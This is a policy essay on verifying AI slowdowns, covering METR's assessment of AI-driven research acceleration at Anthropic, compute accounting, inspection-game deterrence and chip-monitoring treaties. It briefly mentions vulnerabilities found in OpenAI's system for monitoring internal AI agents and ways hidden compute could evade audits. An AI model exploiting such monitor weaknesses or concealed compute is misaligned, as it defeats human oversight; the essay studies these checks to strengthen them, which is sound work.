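METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of what inspectors can find out. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which also determines whether Anthropic has reached its policy threshold for accelerated research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

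*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to. It worked from the company's records and explanations from the company's researchers, so it could catch inconsistencies but would have struggled to detect carefully falsified records.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of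 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

An outsider would have had trouble doing this analysis. Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most employees, including models it never released, so METR could place them on one timeline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that a single model had jumped ahead while the underlying rate stayed the same. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published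 earlier.

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

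The public statement was therefore true of the central estimate but gave readers a poor idea of how close that estimate was to two, the threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. No outsider could have found the difference between the public and private versions without reading the private one.

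### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted evidence: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a list of what has sped up the leading company's research would be useful to any competitor. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive was behind a particular one. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer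 redactions but would accept them if the alternative was no report. He endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version, which would let elected officials check METR's reasoning without giving the redacted material to competitors.

Outsiders can at least check whether the published parts fit together. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attempts this. She works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Her reasoning runs as follows:

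- Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and compute for experiments is fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so by four to nine times.
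- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months of faster progress, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped them up by a factor of about 12 on average. This is encouragingly close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's figure rests on a deliberately simple model, so the two could easily agree by chance.

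Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold. The company declared this itself four days later. METR's scrutiny may have hastened that declaration, although Anthropic had hinted at it in its prospectus before METR published.

### Keeping accounts of compute

METR measured the results of Anthropic's research. Inspectors could also measure what goes into it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". In September the company published a snapshot of how it divides its compute and the method it used, so that other developers could produce comparable figures. Anthropic expects this division to change if companies agree to slow down, and plans to have embedded evaluators monitor it.

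METR's assessment was supposed to include the first check of how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The published snapshot is therefore still Anthropic's statement about itself, even though Anthropic thinks this input is the easiest to verify.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a checkable version. A company would start by logging every workload on its chips, along with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and other details that depend on the kind of work.

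| Workload | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started in turn |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, and whether any of it feeds into training |
| Running models for the company's own use | The same, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
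| Monitoring | Who owns the job, the model, the amount of text, and the workload under watch |

The log also includes transcripts of what models read and wrote, except where a customer's contract forbids the company from keeping them. AI agents now launch experiments themselves, so an auditor who finds a large unexplained job could use the links between jobs to trace it to the agent and the person responsible.

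The company would next convert its different chips into a common unit, such as the H100, and sort the workloads by purpose. Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work anything that helps make models more capable, including testing algorithms, preparing data, training models, and running models to support these tasks. They admit they cannot define the category precisely. It includes work that improves both safety and capability, such as a technique that makes a model safer and more useful to customers by making it follow instructions more reliably. This rule stops companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety but may also discourage some useful safety research.

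Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the resulting split, with its method, an estimate of the error, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as something other than capabilities. These projects would be chosen at random, with each project's chance proportional to its size. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of the compute in this category, 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be 45% in one report and about 91% over four. A reader would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled from the company's own description.

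An outside auditor would then verify the figures. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents that carry a penalty for misreporting, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect this to make executives check their own companies more carefully, since a chief executive who signs the figures would want to be sure they are right. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide a project from them.

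### From 66% to 20%

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is not slowing down spends 66% of its compute on capabilities. This seems to include 64% for research and 2% for serving customers whose conversations go into training. Under pacing, the capabilities share falls to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from about a fifth to 51%.

IFP, a think tank, proposes a similar kind of pacing. Its proposal would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encourage any company that passed one to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models and building applications for them. Keeping this promise would cost a company less than a simple pause, because it could earn money from the chips it moved from research to customers, if customers wanted the extra capacity.

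But a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research does not cap the amount. A company that kept the share at 20% while its stock of chips doubled would be doing twice as much of this research. Any agreement would have to account for that growth or limit chip-hours directly.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic accounts would be good enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under commercial pressure would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that more robust auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. If that 6% is a percentage of the company's total compute, as the shares in their example are, a company that reported spending 20% on capabilities might really be spending 26%.

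On that reading, a company with a million chips as fast as the H100 could have 60,000 unaccounted for. At the 40% efficiency assumed in the earlier table, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 48 days, during which the company would publish three or four reports. If the 6% refers only to the declared capabilities work, 12,000 chips would be unaccounted for, and they would need about 240 days.

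Even the larger error would be tolerable for verifying a slowdown. A fall from 66% to 26% would still cut capabilities research by three-fifths, which would be clearly distinguishable from no slowdown. But the same error would be far too large for enforcing a ban on untested training runs above 10^26 operations. The 48 days are close to a worst case, because a secret run could not use all the compute covered by the error. Much of that compute could be idle chips and misfiled experiments scattered around the company, whereas a large training run needs many chips connected together. But an inspector could not assume that the missing chips were scattered, and would need technical checks on the logs or the chips themselves to find out.

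### Consent, candour and outside firms

METR's access and the audit of compute accounts are both insecure while they depend on the company's consent. Anthropic could drop the check on its compute because no law required it, and METR has acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. *send them in*, an essay on American AI policy, proposes that the US government empower outside evaluators and guarantee their access to the leading companies. It argues, partly on political grounds, that this would be a more moderate start than an aggressive government takeover of AI oversight. A takeover might not survive opposition from those who want faster development, and could put security agencies in charge with little democratic control. Guaranteed access would also deal with the most serious of Gyges's objections, since a company could no longer dismiss an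 evaluator whose findings it disliked.

Short visits by invitation are useful, but they can end before inspectors have checked whether the company fixed the problems they found. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this. An evaluator who stayed at the company could have checked the fixes.

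Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

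The public record does not show who is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But other employees may not know what they are allowed to say, and many will say less to avoid the risk. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for anyone who follows them, would help whichever account is correct. METR's work at Anthropic relied on about 15 interviews, so a few nervous employees could have noticeably affected it.

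Evaluators cannot inspect companies that stay outside the scheme. Compute held outside the company is one of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen, partly because a company could exploit it without lying outright. An auditor who checks one company's chips thoroughly may miss research that a partner does for it elsewhere. Developers that admit no evaluators could also keep accelerating while the others slow down. American law could bring developers under its jurisdiction into the scheme, but not those in China. Amodei leaves Chinese developers to the last step of his plan, where he accepts that verifying compliance will be a serious challenge.

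## The case for monitoring chips under an agreement between states

Even if Congress passed the laws Amodei wants and evaluators worked inside every leading American AI company, the Chinese government would have little reason to believe their reports. The evaluators would be subject to American law, and the US government could hide a military project from them or order them not to mention it. American officials would distrust a Chinese auditor for the same reasons. If the two countries agree to limit AI development, each will want to check the other's compliance itself.

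Each government has a reason to cheat on an agreement to slow down. Both might prefer a slower and safer pace to a race, but each would do better still if it raced while the other held back, and would do worst if it held back alone. Racing is therefore the better choice for each government whatever the other does, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a government may accept limits if it can tell whether its rival is keeping to them. They expect an agreement to have little effect on what states do if nobody can detect cheating. For example, they think robust agreements about creating cyberweapons are infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. They consider AI more promising because it depends on physical chips.

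Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. A government gains little from learning of a secret project after its rival has finished a far more powerful system. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on the mathematics of inspections, uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay in detection at which an agreement can still achieve its purpose.

### How likely detection has to be

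Under simple assumptions, there is an exact answer to how good the monitoring must be. Let a government that keeps the agreement score zero. If it cheats and nobody notices in time, it gains G. If monitors catch it in time, it loses L, through sanctions, say, or because its rival starts racing too. When the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Cheating has a negative expected value, and so does not pay, when p is greater than G / (G + L).

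| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of timely detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| Half the loss from detection | 33% |
| Equal to the loss | 50% |
| 9 times the loss | 90% |
| 99 times the loss | 99% |

This kind of calculation belongs to the theory of inspection games, which grew out of arms-control problems in the 1960s (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995, *Inspection Games*). In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) reach the same condition for a store of spent nuclear fuel. In their example, inspectors make one surprise visit on one of three dates, and the operator of the store succeeds if a theft stays hidden past the critical time. The inspectors' best plan is to pick the date at random, which gives them a one-in-three chance of catching a well-timed theft. A single visit therefore deters the operator only if the loss from getting caught is more than twice the gain.

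In another version, the cheater gains a little more in every period before detection. With the best plan for the single visit, the inspectors catch the cheater after 11/6 periods on average, or five and a half months if a period is three months. The penalty has to outweigh the gain built up over that time. This version may suit AI better, since a secret project could become more useful month by month with no single moment of completion.

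Nobody can put reliable numbers into these formulas. Avenhaus and Krieger note that practitioners had never estimated the gains and losses even for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), though it expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect violations. The formulas still help show what would make an agreement more or less stable.

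An agreement would be much less stable if leaders believed that the first country to build AI capable of rapidly improving itself could disarm its rivals or permanently dominate them. The gain from cheating would then be enormous, and the loss from being caught might be smaller, because a dominant country need not fear sanctions. If the gain were 99 times the loss, monitors would have to catch 99% of attempts in time to deter cheating. If leaders instead expected AI to be a valuable industry in which a rival could catch up after a year or two, much weaker monitoring might be enough.

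No single method is likely to have a 99% chance of exposing a secret project, but several weaker ones together might. If satellites, inspectors and informants each had an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5%. It would take seven such methods to pass 99%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a government that hides a site well from satellites will probably also keep its staff from talking.

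Negotiators can supplement detection by raising the penalty for violations, or by writing the agreement so that a violation small enough to hide is not worth much.

### Declarations, inspections and satellites

Arms-control treaties have usually combined declarations, inspections and national technical means, which are a state's own tools for observing another without its help, such as satellites and intelligence. Under the START treaty of 1991 and its successor New START, signed in 2010, Washington and Moscow told each other how many long-range missiles, bombers and nuclear warheads they had deployed, and where. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could visit a declared base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Every missile had a unique identification number, so the other side could notice if one was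 in the wrong place. Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

A declaration by itself is only another stated commitment, but it makes cheating easier to prove. Once a government has declared where all its missiles are, a missile found anywhere else is a violation, whatever it was for. If an agreement required governments to declare every large data centre, an undeclared one would likewise be a violation, and monitors would not have to work out what its owners had been computing.

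Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence to do this supporting job well. Both can reveal the broad outlines of a country's investment in chips and power stations, which makes it risky to leave a site off the list. But reliable, continuing access to the details of what a rival's data centres compute requires the rival's cooperation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for AI in that many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now an ingredient in making plastics. Governments have to declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors may visit sites making more than 200 tonnes of chemicals in its category. A compute threshold would likewise exempt the small users who make up most of the market. The chemical industry accepted inspections partly because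 of managed access, inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever used this right. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared. Inspectors later found gaps in the declaration, and investigators concluded that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. The treaty did not prevent these attacks, but it made the evidence of them more authoritative.

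The IAEA has the longest experience of checking a technology that has both civilian and military uses. In countries that have accepted its full safeguards, its inspectors look for the removal of nuclear material from declared sites, undeclared production at those sites, and secret material or activities elsewhere in the country. Chip inspectors would similarly have to look for missing chips, forbidden training runs in declared data centres, and hidden data centres.

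The IAEA used to concentrate on the sites that governments declared. In the early 1990s the world learned of nuclear activities at undeclared sites, most notably in Iraq. In response, the agency began offering governments an additional protocol in 1997, which gave it more information and access so that it could check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the earlier mistake.

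The agency's record is mixed. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows?*, Roberts finds that the agency detected violations in only one of the cases he examines, North Korea. He adds that governments cannot rely on safeguards for a quick reaction and do not agree on how to treat suspected violators. Avenhaus and Krieger also worry that a serious international response may take weeks or months, which can be longer than the cheater needs to finish a weapon. In the formula, p covers only detections that the other side can act on.

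Governments can test verification methods before they agree on a treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping to advance arms-control agreements. In an equivalent experiment for AI, each country would try out monitoring equipment in one of the other's data centres that does no military work.

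### A significant quantity of compute

The IAEA cannot measure deterrence directly, so it plans its inspections around how much missing nuclear material would matter and how soon inspectors would have to notice. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The "conversion time" is the time needed to turn that material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

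| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that the cheater has already built the necessary plants and tested every process. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should aim to detect a theft within roughly the conversion time, although they can take longer in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of plutonium metal much more often than a store of reactor fuel.

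The equivalent question for AI is how much hidden compute would matter, and for how long. Using 10^26 FLOP as a proxy for the amount that matters and assuming 40% efficiency, as before, gives the number of hidden H100s a cheater would need to reach that total before the monitors noticed.

| Time until monitors would notice | Hidden H100s needed | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | about 410,000 | 530 MW |
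| 30 days | about 96,000 | 123 MW |
| 90 days | about 32,000 | 41 MW |
| 1 year | about 7,900 | 10 MW |

The faster monitors can detect cheating, the larger the cluster a cheater needs to finish a run before being caught, and larger clusters are easier to find. Monitors who visited suspicious sites within a month would mainly have to worry about installations that use as much power as a large town, but if they took a year, they would have to find clusters a twelfth of that size. At the H100's full listed speed, which inspectors would again have to allow for, a year-long run would need about 3,200 chips.

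The IAEA distinguishes a sudden theft of nuclear material from the gradual removal of small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. A government could build a hidden cluster in the same gradual way. If factories shipped three million chips a year and the accounts could be wrong by 1%, the government could collect 30,000 chips a year without causing a noticeable discrepancy.

The weak point in this calculation is the 10^26 figure. The IAEA's 8 kg figure is based on the physics of explosives and rarely needs revising, but nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at any particular number of operations, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, the number of chips needed would drop from the table's 32,000 to about 1,200 after three years. It also depends on the cheater's software. A government that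 had stolen a leading model could use its hidden chips to run copies of it as researchers, and might make substantial progress without a large training run.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

*If you can't trust then verify*, an essay about a proposed method for checking data centres, argues that AI is comparable to nuclear technology because most of the risk in each case depends on a single scarce resource, chips or fissile material. A monitor who tracks that resource does not have to track every scientist.

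| Nuclear weapons | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Chips | Ordinary businesses use chips in huge numbers |
| Enrichment plants | Chip factories | Chip factories mostly serve legitimate customers |
| Reactors | Data centres | A data centre looks much the same whatever it computes |
| A finished weapon | A trained model | Anyone who obtains a model can copy it |

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material, partly because their supply is highly concentrated, as the blog Continuations points out. They are also separate objects with serial numbers, whereas the IAEA has to track powders and liquids, some of which go missing in normal processing.

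But a chip leaves much less evidence of how its owner has used it. IAEA inspectors can test environmental samples for traces of undeclared nuclear work. A forbidden training run leaves no residue in the building, and counting the chips afterward wouldn't reveal it, because they would all still be there.

Governments can restrict highly enriched uranium tightly with little harm to everyone else because few businesses need it, but banks, hospitals and research laboratories run on chips. Harack and colleagues observe that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting these cards from an agreement would leave a good deal of AI work outside the rules, but including them would extend inspections into ordinary trade. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on compute could threaten privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power.

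The most important difference between AI models and nuclear weapons may be that a stolen model can be copied, and nobody can keep track of the copies. Chip monitoring can only limit the scale at which those copies run. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful while the leading systems need enormous clusters to build and use, and it becomes less useful as smaller clusters suffice.

### What Harack and colleagues think states could verify

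Harack and colleagues ask which kinds of agreement states could verify, and do not recommend one particular limit. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve quickly, militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. A system that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

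If the assumption about small data centres is right, inspectors cannot check only a few giant sites, because a government could split a forbidden training run among dozens of small ones.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
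| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They find that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with only existing hardware. Verifying rules for AI development in data centres would take major investment, but they think it could be done within a few years. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, because few militaries would let a rival examine them closely. They also find that governments can make later agreements cheaper and safer by acting now, for example by tracking AI chips and building AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment.

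For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose installing equipment that records what the chips process in a form the data centre's owner cannot later alter. The records would then be tested in a neutral facility that both sides have inspected and neither can spy on. Negotiators would still have to decide whether the rules should cover training, later adjustments to a model or its everyday use, and how sure each side has to be that the other is complying. Harack and colleagues see these open choices as an advantage, because having more details to trade makes the two sides more likely to find a deal that both accept.

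The main weakness of this approach is the delay, because five years is a long time at the present rate of AI progress. States cannot yet verify compliance with an agreement to regulate data centres, which is the agreement that matters most for slowing AI down. The forecast also depends on governments making a serious effort. Without one, Harack and colleagues expect AI computation to stay largely unverifiable.

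AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends starting with inspectors instead of new equipment. They would work alongside the staff of companies and data centres in both countries, where they could question employees and examine the hardware by hand. Inspectors could start sooner, but they would see more secrets, which is the main security drawback of using them instead of equipment.

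### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for what an agreement should limit is *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Six people wrote it, including Dean and Larsen, who also devised the compute accounts for companies. *Plan A* says that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, would probably end with either humanity losing control or a tiny group holding unprecedented power.

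In its *AI 2040* announcement, the AI Futures Project presents its plan as a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms-control deal, which would let both countries take the time to make their systems safe without worrying that the other was racing ahead.

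Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, gives an account of how the deal works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They order the companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers, with auditors from both countries to check.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them.
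- They move the chips they have found to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors can inspect and equip with monitoring technology.

Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop, less than the five years Harack and colleagues give for regulating data centres. He has recommended grants to organisations building it, so he is not a neutral judge. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists some of what is missing, including a way to refit existing data centres so that they can run models but not train them.

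The deal allows AI development to continue under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments raise together. Companies still train and sell models, but they must publish their research, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders. Progress speeds up in the early 2030s, then pauses mid-decade, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Researchers use these systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

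### Why hiding 1.5% might not pay

The 98.5% figure is a share of chips, not the chance of catching a cheater. A government might be able to hide the remaining 1.5% with little risk of discovery. According to the paper, such a small hoard would not be worth much for a long time, so a low p in the deterrence condition is acceptable for small violations, where G should be low too.

In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. At 40% efficiency, it could perform 10^26 operations in six days and break a rule based on that threshold. But the world in the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them doing AI research, so the secret project has only about 0.5% as much compute as is used for that research. By the scenario's estimate, the project would need more than a decade to reach an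 intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The scenario therefore defines a significant quantity of compute relative to what everyone else has, which gives monitors years to notice a violation.

This is a reasonable way to define the quantity if compute drives most progress. It is less reassuring if a small group can do as well with better ideas, especially since the plan requires everyone to publish theirs. The plan is meant to limit this danger by having the permitted companies improve their models mainly through larger training runs, which a small secret project cannot copy. If the calculation is wrong and the project needs three years instead of ten, the monitors have to find it much sooner.

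The plan also raises the penalty for cheating. The scenario includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a term modelled on the nuclear doctrine under which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under this version, a country caught breaking the deal could lose its data centres. The threat makes L larger if the cheater believes its rival would carry it out.

### Agreements that end in the open

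Alexander does not expect the deal to last indefinitely. Chips and algorithms will keep improving until somebody can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's equipment, and inspectors could not then find everyone who might be doing so. The hidden 1.5% also becomes more dangerous with time. Treaties also collapse. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Astral Codex Ten also mentions the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The plan is therefore to get the benefits of the agreement within a decade or two.

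The Iranian case shows a gap in the deterrence condition. When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. Better detection would not have saved the agreement, because the government that ended it had no need to cheat. An AI agreement could end the same way, with one side announcing its withdrawal and using its declared chips for unrestricted training. Monitoring would give the other side prompt warning, but at the speeds in the table above, a country with 410,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10^26 operations within a week. To survive a change of government, an agreement would also have to leave each country with little to gain from a head start of a few weeks.

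## The case against making restraint depend on verification

Proposals for inspectors and chip monitoring assume that governments and companies would hold back if they could check that their rivals were doing the same. Some sceptics think the rivals do not want to hold back, others that they would never accept inspections, and others that no inspections would satisfy politicians who already dislike the agreement. If any of these sceptics is right, waiting for verification could mean giving up restraint that was available without it.

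Governments often agree to arms control without verification. According to AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all. The series calls this a fragile political choice, and in it Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) argue that an agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. The 40% figure does not contradict their argument, because it includes agreements whether or not they worked.

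### When a rival does not want to stop

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. This would give each country warning of the other's progress without capping it. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expected a short lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if scrambling to answer a surprise would hurt them more than secrecy would help. But if a large enough lead would be decisive, the country in front would have no reason to join, and verification, he writes, "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

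Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, similarly asks whether rivals will negotiate at all before asking how to enforce what they agree. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects to comparing AI with weapons at all. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over its inputs: compute, chip factories, talent and energy. The institute therefore calls it a "category error" to treat AI as something to count and cap.

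Verification can still let governments act on an interest they already share, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but it can't help with a government that would rather race even if its rival were certain to stop. As for the charge of a category error, inspectors can count two of the think tank's four inputs, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already covers chemicals with everyday uses. The charge is stronger against caps, because a cap on chips would also limit hospitals and banks.

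Even someone who accepts Daley's point has a reason to develop verification early. Harack and colleagues think states would need a few years of serious effort before they could verify compliance with rules for data centres. A government could change its mind about the race much faster, for example after a serious accident, and without tested equipment it could offer its rival little except a promise.

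### Inspections that reveal too much

Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that money if they agreed to arm less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why they rarely do, because a country could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors learn more than whether the country is cheating. For example, a team that confirms a base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

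Coe and Vaynman model two countries, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. Let p again be the chance that monitors detect cheating in time. The deterrence condition sets a minimum for p, below which cheating pays. Coe and Vaynman add a maximum. Above it, inspections reveal so much that the watching country would do better to exploit the information, by attacking or building up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if

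minimum p for deterrence ≤ maximum p for safety.

Suppose deterrence requires at least an 80% chance of detection, but the inspected country is safe only if that chance is no higher than 60%. No level of inspection will then work, even though both countries would be better off with an agreement. If redesigned inspections kept the country safe up to a 90% chance of detection, any level between 80% and 90% would work.

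In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected country would lose nothing by accepting near-perfect monitoring. The other would learn of any cheating at once, so it could respond at least as well as if there had been no agreement.

This result may not carry over to AI. In the model, arming is purely a cost, so two countries that give it up always have savings to share. AI development also produces useful and profitable products, so a country might refuse to limit it even under perfect monitoring. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge a similar gap, that the model leaves out the civilian value of motor vehicles. In the 1920s, governments could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost that value.

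The trade-off is worst when the banned activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Nuclear reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so a ban on making fissile material is easier to verify than a ban on turning it into bombs, which could happen at many military bases. AI data centres are also large, but Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. Monitors there could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where the bottlenecks are.

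Coe and Vaynman test their account on three periods.

- **Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.** Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. The office that had concealed the programmes also ran his security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and invaded in 2003.
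- **The years between the world wars.** The naval powers limited their large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see one under construction. They agreed no limits on aircraft, because factories making commercial planes could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".
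- **The Cold War.** In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. In the second round, it proposed inspecting a single missile factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. This proposal led to the treaty of 1987.

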